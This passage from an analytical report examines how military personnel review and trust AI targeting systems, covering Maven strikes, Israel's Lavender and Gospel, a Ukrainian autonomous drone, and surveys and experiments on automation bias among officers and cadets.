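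Investigators need records to check a strike afterward, and an earlier case suggests those records may not exist. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Tech Policy Press, when asked about AI's role in reported civilian deaths from the 2024 strikes, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If that is true, investigators could not determine whether the software misled anyone. The target-selection records proposed in the Senate committee's draft would address this problem.

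### How long reviewers may have had

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of review time. If *N* people are on duty for *H* hours and share *V* targets, each target gets on average 60 × *N* × *H* / *V* minutes of one person's attention. Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets, so the last column below assumes a 20-person cell, as in the Army's exercises. The bottom row uses the goal, quoted by C4ISRNET in 2024, of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. No source shows that any unit has reached it in combat.

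| Pace | One person who must see every target | Twenty people who divide the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 300 to 500 targets a day | 2.9 to 4.8 minutes | 58 to 96 minutes |
| Goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The calculation assumes that reviewers work around the clock in shifts, do nothing else and give every target equal time. The two columns differ so much because a headquarters can add analysts but usually not commanders. A general who personally approved every first-day target would have had about 86 seconds for each, even working 24 hours without a break. In practice commanders delegate approval or approve targets in groups, so the scrutiny of each target depends on someone else's check.

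The estimate also assumes that people review targets on the day of the strike, which is probably wrong for the first day of a planned war. If 20 people had been on duty around the clock for the previous 30 days, reviewing the same 1,000 targets, each target would have had an average of more than 14 hours of attention. The first-day pace therefore does not prove that anyone rushed the decision on the school.

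Checking a different source might have helped a reviewer, but more time with the same wrong database would not have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area at the site appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Someone could have found it in less than the 86 seconds in the worst case above.

Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It has made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, working with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Staff also draw on more public information and review planned targets more strictly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If CNN's sources are right that people ignored the old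 warnings, new ones will help only if someone has to respond to them before the target can go forward.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used two targeting systems in Gaza after October 2023. The Gospel reportedly proposed buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender proposed people, and at one point its database held 37,000 potential targets, mostly suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to Vision of Humanity.

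In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender software marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to check each target independently.

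Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, judge that the early account of decisions within seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. A commander who wants more targets can accept weaker evidence that a person is a militant, much as a technician could lower the imagined munition's threshold from 90 to 80. If one name in ten on a list of 37,000 were wrong, 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, even if the software had worked as instructed.

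This moves much of the responsibility from the reviewer to the commander who chose the cutoff, but review time still matters. A lower cutoff sends more wrong names to the reviewer, so each check has to be more careful. An officer who confirms only that the target is a man cannot tell whether the software has confused him with a militant.

Reviewers formally had the power to reject proposed targets. Analysts decided whether a proposal qualified as a target and passed it to a more senior intelligence officer for confirmation. How often either of them rejected a proposal is unknown. The officers who spoke to +972 were describing their own conduct, so they are less likely to have invented their accounts outright, but a few accounts cannot show what was normal across an army. The military has records that could answer the question, but it also has an obvious interest in how the public sees them.

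### A drone that lost its link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. Some drones now carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The journalist C. J. Chivers described one such attack at the end of 2025. Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was hiding in a building near the occupied village of Borysivka, but jamming had stopped one pilot's two attempts to hit the building with ordinary drones. A second crew then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

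The pilot and his navigator compared the drone's video with a map and agreed on the building. The pilot locked the drone onto it and handed over control. The link failed as the drone descended, but the drone kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the attack hurt anyone inside.

Under the American definitions this was a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person had chosen the building. The two soldiers could take as long to decide as the battery and the jamming allowed, and could refuse until the pilot handed over control. After the link failed, nobody could have called off the attack if a civilian had walked up to the wall. The crew accepted that risk for a short dive, while the imagined munition would pose a similar risk for forty minutes over a whole valley. Engineers far from the front had presumably decided how closely the camera's view had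 to match the chosen target for the drone to keep going, so part of the decision was theirs.

Letting a drone find its own target is much harder. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Suppliers have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so this admission deserves more weight than a promotional video.

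Successful attacks are also easier to document. When a drone loses its link, the pilot usually loses the video too, so if the drone then hits the wrong house, its crew may know only that the screen went blank. The crew near Borysivka knew what their Bumblebee had hit because a second drone was filming.

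## What service members say they trust

Reports that Central Command staff trusted Maven too much come from a few unnamed people. Surveys let researchers ask a whole group of officers the same questions about trust and compare their answers. Much of the American survey evidence comes from Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College. In late 2023 he surveyed officers at two war colleges, from which the military will draw its generals and admirals, and then cadets training to become officers.

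In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) analyzes a conjoint survey he ran in October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint survey, people rate descriptions made up of several features, all varied at random, so the researcher can measure how much each feature affects the ratings. This works better than asking officers directly, because almost all would say that civilian deaths and accuracy matter, but few could say how much.

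### What the officers read

Every scenario began with a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a "peer adversary," a country of similar military strength. A computer then filled in nine features.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space |
| Purpose | Strikes, protection, intelligence collection or relaying communications, among others |
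| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed (people keep some control) or full |
| Civilian deaths | Several ranges, the lowest 0–2 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | Several ranges, the lowest 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high |
| Regulation | None, American or international |
| Another country with the technology | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia |

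The officer rated trust in the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), then did the same for eight more scenarios with different combinations.

In an earlier article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko reported that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. Because each officer rated several versions, researchers can compare features fairly precisely, but the ratings still reflect the opinions of only about 100 people. Lushenko called the officers a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and wrote that they did not represent the Army, the Navy or the military as a whole. By 2026 he was making a stronger claim about a narrower group, describing them as representative of senior officers at the two colleges.

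The officers do not seem to have answered at random. Lushenko showed them one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time. He also checked how long they took, treating one minute as the minimum for an attentive respondent. An officer who finished in one minute would have spent less than seven seconds on each scenario, which is hardly enough time to weigh nine features.

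### How to read a drop of .09

Lushenko converted the ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1, so that a 3 became .5, and calculated marginal means. The marginal mean for full autonomy is the average rating of all scenarios with a fully autonomous system, whatever their other eight features were. Those features varied at random, so they should be about the same on average in scenarios with and without full autonomy. Any large difference in average ratings is therefore probably due to autonomy.

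The marginal mean was .68 for systems that kept some human control and .59 for fully autonomous ones. On the original scale, the average rating fell from 3.72 to 3.36, a little over a third of one step. The drop would be the same if 36 of every 100 officers rated fully autonomous systems one step lower and the other 64 rated both types the same.

| Version | Marginal mean | On the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
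| Maximum precision | .70 | 3.80 |
| Some human control | .68 | 3.72 |
| Intelligence collection | .68 | 3.72 |
| International regulation | .67 | 3.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | 3.68 |
| American regulation | .66 | 3.64 |
| Protection | .66 | 3.64 |
| Substantial precision | .62 | 3.48 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | 3.36 |
| Full autonomy | .59 | 3.36 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | .58 | 3.32 |
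| Most civilian deaths | .47 | 2.88 |

Lushenko often describes such differences as changes in the "probability" of trust, but he measured how far the average rating moved along a scale. A drop of .09 does not mean that nine officers in 100 stopped trusting the system, because an officer whose rating falls from 5 to 4 still trusts it.

The average ratings also seem to show less skepticism than Lushenko's summaries suggest. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he wrote that service members "question the merits of human-machine teaming," but the average rating across all scenarios was about .65, or 3.6 out of 5. Even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint, and the only average in the table below it was for the most civilian deaths. The officers' trust was clearly conditional, but these ratings are closer to mild trust than to distrust.

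### Precision, purpose and control

Trust rose by .11 from the lowest level of precision to the highest, mostly in the last step, from substantial to maximum precision. One officer wrote that for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable," precision should be above 95 percent. The imagined loitering munition, at 95 percent in open desert and 70 percent in a town, would just miss that standard in the desert and fall far short in the town. The standard is also fairly easy to meet. By the rule of three, about 60 test flights without an error would be enough to support it. It still allows nearly one wrong identification in 20, so an officer who thought about it in those terms might ask for more precision.

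Purpose mattered less. Compared with strikes, intelligence collection raised trust by .07 and protection raised it by .05, though the latter was significant only at the 10 percent level. Purpose had more effect in combination with autonomy. Full autonomy in a strike system, the combination in the munition's search mode, lowered trust by .12.

Officers trusted manually operated systems less than mixed ones, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that their trust did not simply increase with human control. Perhaps they saw little point in an AI system that a person has to run by hand. "Mixed" could describe either a semi-autonomous munition or an autonomous one that an operator supervises, and the ratings do not show which kind they would prefer.

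### Civilian deaths and the meaning of the rating

Civilian deaths affected trust ratings more than any other factor. Trust fell by .31 between the lowest and highest numbers of deaths, which is more than one point on the original scale and more than three times the effect of full autonomy. The marginal mean was .47 at the highest number, so it must have been about .78 at the lowest, or 4.1 out of 5.

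Some officers explained how they weighed civilian deaths against soldiers' lives. One distrusted any system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save two soldiers at most, but would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers." The law of war instead prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. The officer's rule could be looser or stricter than the law, depending on the attack, so a commander who applied it to the munition would still need the legal adviser.

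But these ratings may not measure trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it will reliably perform as expected, but in his scenarios officers learn the outcome before they rate the system. A machine that kills 1,000 civilians every time is predictable, so an officer who rates it 1 is condemning the result rather than doubting the machine's reliability. The brigade commander with the munition, by contrast, has a good idea of the valley, the time limit and the radar but does not know whether a farm truck will drive in.

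The large effect of civilian deaths is good evidence that these officers care about civilians when they know the number of deaths. It is weaker evidence about what would make them trust a weapon before that number is known. The effect of precision is a better guide to that earlier trust, because a commander can learn a weapon's precision from a test report before using it.

Lushenko notes that some scholars call the kind of trust he describes "calibrated." His results partly support that description, since trust rose as precision rose. But because the machine was hypothetical, nobody can say whether 3.8 out of 5 is the right amount of trust.

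### Regulation at home and abroad

Lushenko stresses international oversight and concludes that officials could raise trust by explaining how American policy fits international law. In his data, international regulation raised trust by .09 over no regulation, about as much as keeping some human control did. By contrast, an earlier survey of the American public by Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that regulation had no effect on support for AI.

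Officers' ratings favored some regulation over none, but did not favor international regulation over American. International regulation scored .67 and American regulation .66, a difference of .04 of a step on the original scale, which Lushenko reports was not statistically significant. The emphasis on international rules rests mainly on comments from individual officers. One of them trusted American regulation but thought international oversight was important "to ensure compliance to international laws rather than US domestic law."

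The officers were also rating international rules that barely exist, since no binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An American officer's trust will depend on American rules for some time. The survey suggests that these rules could raise trust about as much as international ones, if officers know about them and believe they work.

### Congressional approval

Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI gave ratings .14 higher than others. This difference is larger than the effect of autonomy or regulation, but it is weaker evidence because congressional approval was not one of the nine features. Lushenko asked the officers about their own beliefs after they had rated the scenarios, then checked which beliefs went with higher trust.

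Lushenko's result shows that officers' support for congressional approval and their trust tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. A computer randomly chose which officers saw a fully autonomous system, but their views on congressional approval were not randomly assigned. Officers who endorse approval may differ from the rest in age, service or politics, or may think well of institutions in general, including the ones that build weapons. Lushenko adjusted for several other characteristics, but no such adjustment can cover every difference. He writes that authorization by Congress "enhances" trust, which the result does not establish, and suggests that it may help shield commanders from blame.

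Even that association may be due to chance. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, so if there were no real link, a gap this large would still appear between 5 and 10 times in 100. A researcher who checks ten unrelated beliefs should expect about one to pass such a test by chance. The comparison is also between people, so it depends on fewer than 100 officers, however many scenarios each one rated. Lushenko could settle the question by adding a tenth feature to the scenarios, so that Congress has approved the technology in half of them.

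### A battlefield survey in the war room

The 2026 article is about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making," when leaders debate whether to use force abroad. In his earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko presented the same survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield.

The earlier description fits the scenario better. In the scenario, the war has already started and the Army has adopted a technology that conducts strikes, collects intelligence or relays messages. None of its features involves a president, a war plan or a choice between fighting and negotiating. An officer's rating of 4 out of 5 for a strike drone is therefore not an opinion about software that advises a president to start a war.

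Lushenko's defense is that senior officers probably apply the same standards at every level because they have to connect battlefield operations with strategy. He invites scholars who disagree to rewrite the scenarios around strategic decisions. His argument is plausible for some features, since an officer who dislikes civilian deaths on the battlefield will presumably dislike them in a war plan. But in the same article he cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and another of his own surveys supports this. The conjoint results are therefore stronger evidence about weapons like the munition, and weaker evidence about advice to presidents, than the article's title suggests.

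### Officers who support what they do not trust

In the same month and at the same two colleges, Lushenko ran a simpler experiment, which he described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023). He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI with different combinations of decision level and oversight, and a baseline group read a description that specified neither.

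| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions (single battles) | "Centaur": people direct machines in combat | "Minotaur": machines direct people in combat |
| Strategic decisions (the whole war) | "Mosaic": AI helps leaders plan the war | "Singleton": AI shapes the course of the war |

In Greek myth, a centaur has a human head on a horse's body, and a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke had made the same contrast in an article that the Army War College's podcast, Conversations on Strategy, lists as "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs."

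Officers rated their trust in the system and their support for it from 1 to 5. They trusted the AI strategist least. Their trust in it was 18.8 percent below the baseline group's, and their support was 18.3 percent below. When people oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5 percent below the baseline, but that result was statistically significant in one of Lushenko's tests and not in another.

Of the four types, officers gave the most support to the minotaur, in which machines direct people in combat, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and sees it as a serious problem.

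An officer may, without contradiction, expect the munition to hit some wrong objects and still want the Army to buy it, because a brigade without it would find enemy radars too slowly. The sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic despite serious doubts makes the same kind of choice. Lushenko similarly suggests that officers support such weapons because they shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

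He also suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their own preferences, since the Army and Navy are building their plans around these methods. That would be more worrying, because an officer who feels obliged to approve the munition may keep quiet about its errors, and the Army will then take the approval as a sign that the weapon works. An officer who has weighed those errors against the munition's speed can describe them exactly to the testers. Either officer could give a 4 for support and a 2 for trust.

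Lushenko goes further and asks whether officers might support giving battlefield AI some control over nuclear weapons even if they don't trust it. He admits that this may seem outlandish, and his experiment did not test it. The experiment may also have been small. The article gives no group sizes, but if the experiment included about as many officers as the conjoint survey, each of the five groups had only about 20.

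More educated officers trusted AI less, so Lushenko's proposal to teach officers more about it might lower their trust. That would be an improvement for officers who trust it too much. Officers who feared that the United States would fall behind other countries trusted AI more, but in the conjoint survey it made no difference which other country had the technology. These results are compatible because some other country had the technology in every conjoint scenario. Lushenko could therefore compare a Chinese rival with a French ally, but could not compare scenarios with and without a race.

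### Cadets and their future commanders

Most of the people who launch the munition will be much younger than war college students. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. He reported for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

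Lushenko does not attribute this to naive optimism, and the pattern partly supports him, because the cadets accepted errors most readily when they got something in return. That tolerance could still cause trouble in a brigade. A colonel might send the munition into the valley assuming that the operator will be suspicious of every label, while the lieutenant in charge considers a few wrong targets acceptable if the radars are destroyed. The check the colonel has in mind may then not happen, so the colonel would have to write it into the orders.

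It is unclear whether the difference between cadets and war-college students will last. Cadets may trust AI more because they have no experience of combat or of answering for a mistaken strike. If so, they will grow more cautious with time. But they are also younger, and if their generation trusts software more, they will still trust it as generals in the 2040s. Only a survey that follows the same people for years could distinguish between these explanations.

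*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) starts from the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. According to Lushenko's later summary, the cadets accepted some help from AI but did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. The war-college officers hold a similar view, though the cadets are more forgiving of errors.

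### Troops who call in air strikes

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who work with ground troops and direct aircraft or artillery onto nearby targets. These service members have a more immediate stake in a weapon's reliability because a bomb may land on them if a pilot misreads their instructions.

Macdonald and Schneider found that these specialists' choice of aircraft depended on danger, and that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. The researchers described this preference in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 and published a longer study in 2019. Drone operators were among those who disputed the findings.

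The survey covered drones that people flew by remote control, with humans deciding when to fire, and not AI-enabled weapons. The specialists were choosing between a human in a cockpit and a human at a distant console, and under fire they wanted the one in the cockpit. Keeping a person in the loop was not enough to make them equally willing to rely on the drone. They may have believed that a pilot overhead sees more or feels more urgency, or they may have had more practice with crewed aircraft.

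Lushenko's scenarios specified how much control people kept, but not who those people were or where they were. For infantry near the valley, it could matter a lot whether the munition's operator is in the next trench or in Nevada. A survey that varied both the operator's location and the machine's autonomy could show how much trust depends on each.

### Other ranks and other armies

There is much less evidence from outside the American officer corps. The closest evidence for enlisted soldiers is the Army laboratory's flawed questionnaire on armed drones and robots. Those soldiers had at least handled the machines, whereas the officers in Lushenko's surveys were responding to descriptions.

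Lushenko argues that his findings may hold in other countries, and cites a study of British officers as support. That study, by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, is about human augmentation, not AI. Human augmentation means using science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal limits, temporarily or permanently. In nine focus groups and a survey of 43 serving personnel, the researchers asked how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were for such technology. The principles included informed consent, privacy and human dignity.

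There is some overlap, since international law and accountability were also on the list. But a soldier's wish to give informed consent before taking a drug doesn't show whether they think a munition should choose its own targets. Lushenko also mentions studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, which he considers more descriptive than experimental. Such studies can record what those soldiers think, but can't show which features of a machine would change their minds.

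British thinking on the subject has focused more on organizations. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) drew on interviews with experts and users. They argue that commanders and operators need to trust an AI system's purpose, its data inputs, how it works and its outputs. They think the hardest part is trust in the organization around the system, including its command structure, training and leadership. They add that people who trust a mature system probably also trust its supplier.

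If they are right, a soldier's trust in the munition is partly trust in the testers, the program manager and the brigade commander. The nine features in Lushenko's survey include almost nothing about these people. Officers learned how precise a system was and whether regulation existed, but not who had measured the precision, whether senior officials had reviewed the weapon, or how its operators were trained. The survey therefore cannot show whether the cuts to the Pentagon's test office will reduce trust, or whether a senior review increases it, as Horowitz expects. Lushenko could find out fairly easily by telling half the officers that an independent office had tested the system and the other half that the supplier had.

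### Ratings and orders

An officer who rates the munition 2 out of 5 can raise doubts about its reliability but will normally still have to launch it if ordered, because such doubts do not by themselves make an order unlawful. Lushenko acknowledges that even senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI, though their rank gives them some say in how the military develops it and trains people to use it.

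Distrust can still change how people carry out the order. A doubtful operator might ask for a second drone to look at the target, or use the first mode whenever the rules allow a choice. That could save the farm truck, but it could also give the radar crew time to pack up and leave. Lushenko warns that skeptical users may intervene so often that they lose the benefit of the machine. A rating of 2 does not show whether an operator would act differently, or how.

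High trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Lushenko claims that his findings contradict scholars who think service members defer uncritically to machines, but he collected opinions, and those scholars are describing conduct. An officer can sincerely want human oversight of every strike and still spend only 20 seconds on each name when several hundred are waiting for review. To find out whether people defer to machines, researchers have to observe their decisions, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did with 236 West Point cadets.

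The survey setting also matters. Lushenko kept the answers anonymous, so officers could express doubts that might be awkward to raise in front of a general who had just praised the weapon. He notes that leaders shape what their subordinates adopt, and that people sometimes trust a machine because they see others trusting it. He also points out that nobody in the survey was short of sleep or afraid. The answers may therefore be more candid than what officers say at work, but a poorer guide to what they do there.

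The officers' answers are also three years old and predate the war with Iran. Some of those officers may have worked with Maven since then. If Lushenko gave the same nine scenarios to current students at the two colleges, comparing their answers with the earlier ones would show whether a war fought with AI has made officers trust it more or less.

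## How officers and cadets behave in experiments

Researchers can test how people respond when a machine contradicts them by asking them to identify something, showing them the machine's advice and seeing whether they change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy.

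### The aircraft task

Participants looked at a picture of a plane and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The two countries' planes differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Participants practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In the first five, the researchers hid part of the plane but left enough visible for a correct answer. In the last five, they could hide one of the three distinguishing features completely.

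After participants gave a first answer, an adviser said whether the plane was friendly or enemy, and they could keep or change their answer. The adviser was randomly either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described at random as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Whether the advice was right was also random. In roughly one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

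About half of the advice was apparently wrong, even from advisers with "extensive testing", so someone who always followed it would have done no better than chance.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined scores for each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one measure of background. According to their model, people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

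If soldiers follow the same curve, a one-hour briefing on the imagined loitering munition might lead an operator to rely on it more without getting any better at noticing its mistakes. But this part of the study counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the best-informed people may have rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the curve is also least certain at its right-hand end.

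### How often cadets followed wrong advice

For the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues emailed a survey to 529 cadets in a required course on international relations. The 236 who finished it, typically in about 12 minutes, earned a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants might have had no way to check the answer in the harder ones. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 20 times, and civilians did so 143 times. The published rates are 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians.

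Those percentages understate how easily both groups were misled. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI should have given advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. Kahn and colleagues divided by 516, so they seem to have counted all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. If half of the advice was wrong, the correct rates are roughly double those reported.

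| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds, as published | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, from the researchers' model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are close to the doubled rates, which supports this reading of the published figures. Cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about one time in 12 (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), and civilians nearly one time in five (15.0 to 21.3 percent). The intervals do not overlap, so cadets probably do follow wrong advice less often than civilians, but the size of the difference is uncertain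 because cadets made only 20 of these errors.

Even the higher figures may be too low. Some participants who received wrong advice had already given the same wrong answer, so the AI could not mislead them further.

### Did both groups reject good advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They counted a response as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. That seems to include participants whose first answer was already right, who agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch.

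The counts suggest that such people made up most of the total. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 percent. They are unlikely to have been rejecting good advice every time. In practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the planes correctly. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct in about 199 of the 258. It could have corrected a mistake in the other 59, and cadets accepted the correction in 29 of them. By this rough estimate, they rejected useful advice about half the time.

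The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own answers. They could resolve this with data they already have, by counting only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Until someone does that, the equal percentages are weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to AI.

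### Why the cadets did better

The cadets were much better at the task. Civilians got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, barely more than by guessing. A person who recognizes the plane is harder to mislead than one who is guessing, whatever either thinks of AI. But the gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, even though the two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI (.61 for cadets and .59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1). In the model, neither a participant's trust in AI nor their background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is direct evidence that surveys of officers' stated trust in AI may be a poor guide to how they act.

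Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference in how cadets evaluate AI, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits it. Cadets do learn about AI at West Point, but the researchers did not train anyone and had no comparison group of untrained cadets. The academy also selects its students, who may have differed from other young people before their first class. Horowitz told Defense One that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

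Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people began using chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying a plane from its wings does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. This is a fair defense of the task, but it supports the comparison less well, because experience with chatbots that make things up could teach anyone to check a machine's answer. The civilians also came from nine countries. Surveying American students in the same month as the cadets would have removed both doubts.

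### The effect of being told that a system is well tested

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was human or AI. Among the civilians, neither description had a significant effect. (The tables in the paper give higher overall rates of switching than the text, without explaining why, but cadets switched less in both.)

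Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, but it shows only that the cadets pay attention to claims about testing, whether or not the claims are useful. In ordinary life, a well-tested system should make fewer mistakes, so trusting it more would be a sign of calibration. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to accuracy because the computer chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser.

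An army can expect some of its troops to use accurate test results if it shares them. But if a brigade hears only that the munition is "extensively tested", it may rely on the munition more both in the desert and in towns, where testers found it much worse.

### Advice that nobody can check

The headline results cover the rounds in which a participant could see the right answer. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research center, reports that image-recognition software had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in similarly simple situations where people were confident of what they saw. Wrong advice may do little harm when people can look for themselves. The crews of Vincennes and the Patriot batteries could not see the aircraft they fired on, and neither study shows how people behave in that situation.

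A machine's record also affects how closely people watch it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary for the Army War College, presents the same concern as a paradox in which AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The cadets worked with their adviser for ten rounds and had no long run of successes to make them less attentive. An operator who has watched the munition identify 200 radars correctly may check the next one much less carefully than a cadet would.

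The task also could not measure the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. When no advice came, participants had no second chance to answer.

Pfaff points out that an identification has a right answer, at least in principle, while a plan may not. The best available plan may fail, and a bad one may succeed by luck. An officer who can tell when software has mislabeled a truck will not necessarily notice when it has recommended a bad plan.

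### Who feels responsible

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a Belgian experiment in which 36 cadets and officers played drone pilots and decided whether to attack groups of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas, in which an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger friendly troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, sometimes with an AI recommendation. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

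They attacked in 96 percent of the clearly justified cases, 2 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Having less time also lowered the rating, from 73.3 to 70.8.

These differences are statistically significant but small. The drop with AI is about 3 percent of the scale's length, and participants still felt strongly responsible. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and therefore decide differently, but the only effect on decisions they report is from the type of scenario.

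*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar drone task with military cadets and officers, is a more direct test because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Research on other tasks has found that time pressure does matter. In a study by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft, cited by Salatino and colleagues, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the AI's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. It is therefore uncertain how much extra time would help someone who reviews targets, and this may depend on whether they have anything to check in that time.

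A weaker feeling of responsibility does not reduce a commander's duty to answer for a strike. It could matter if people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, but Salatino and colleagues did not test whether they do.

### Acting under orders

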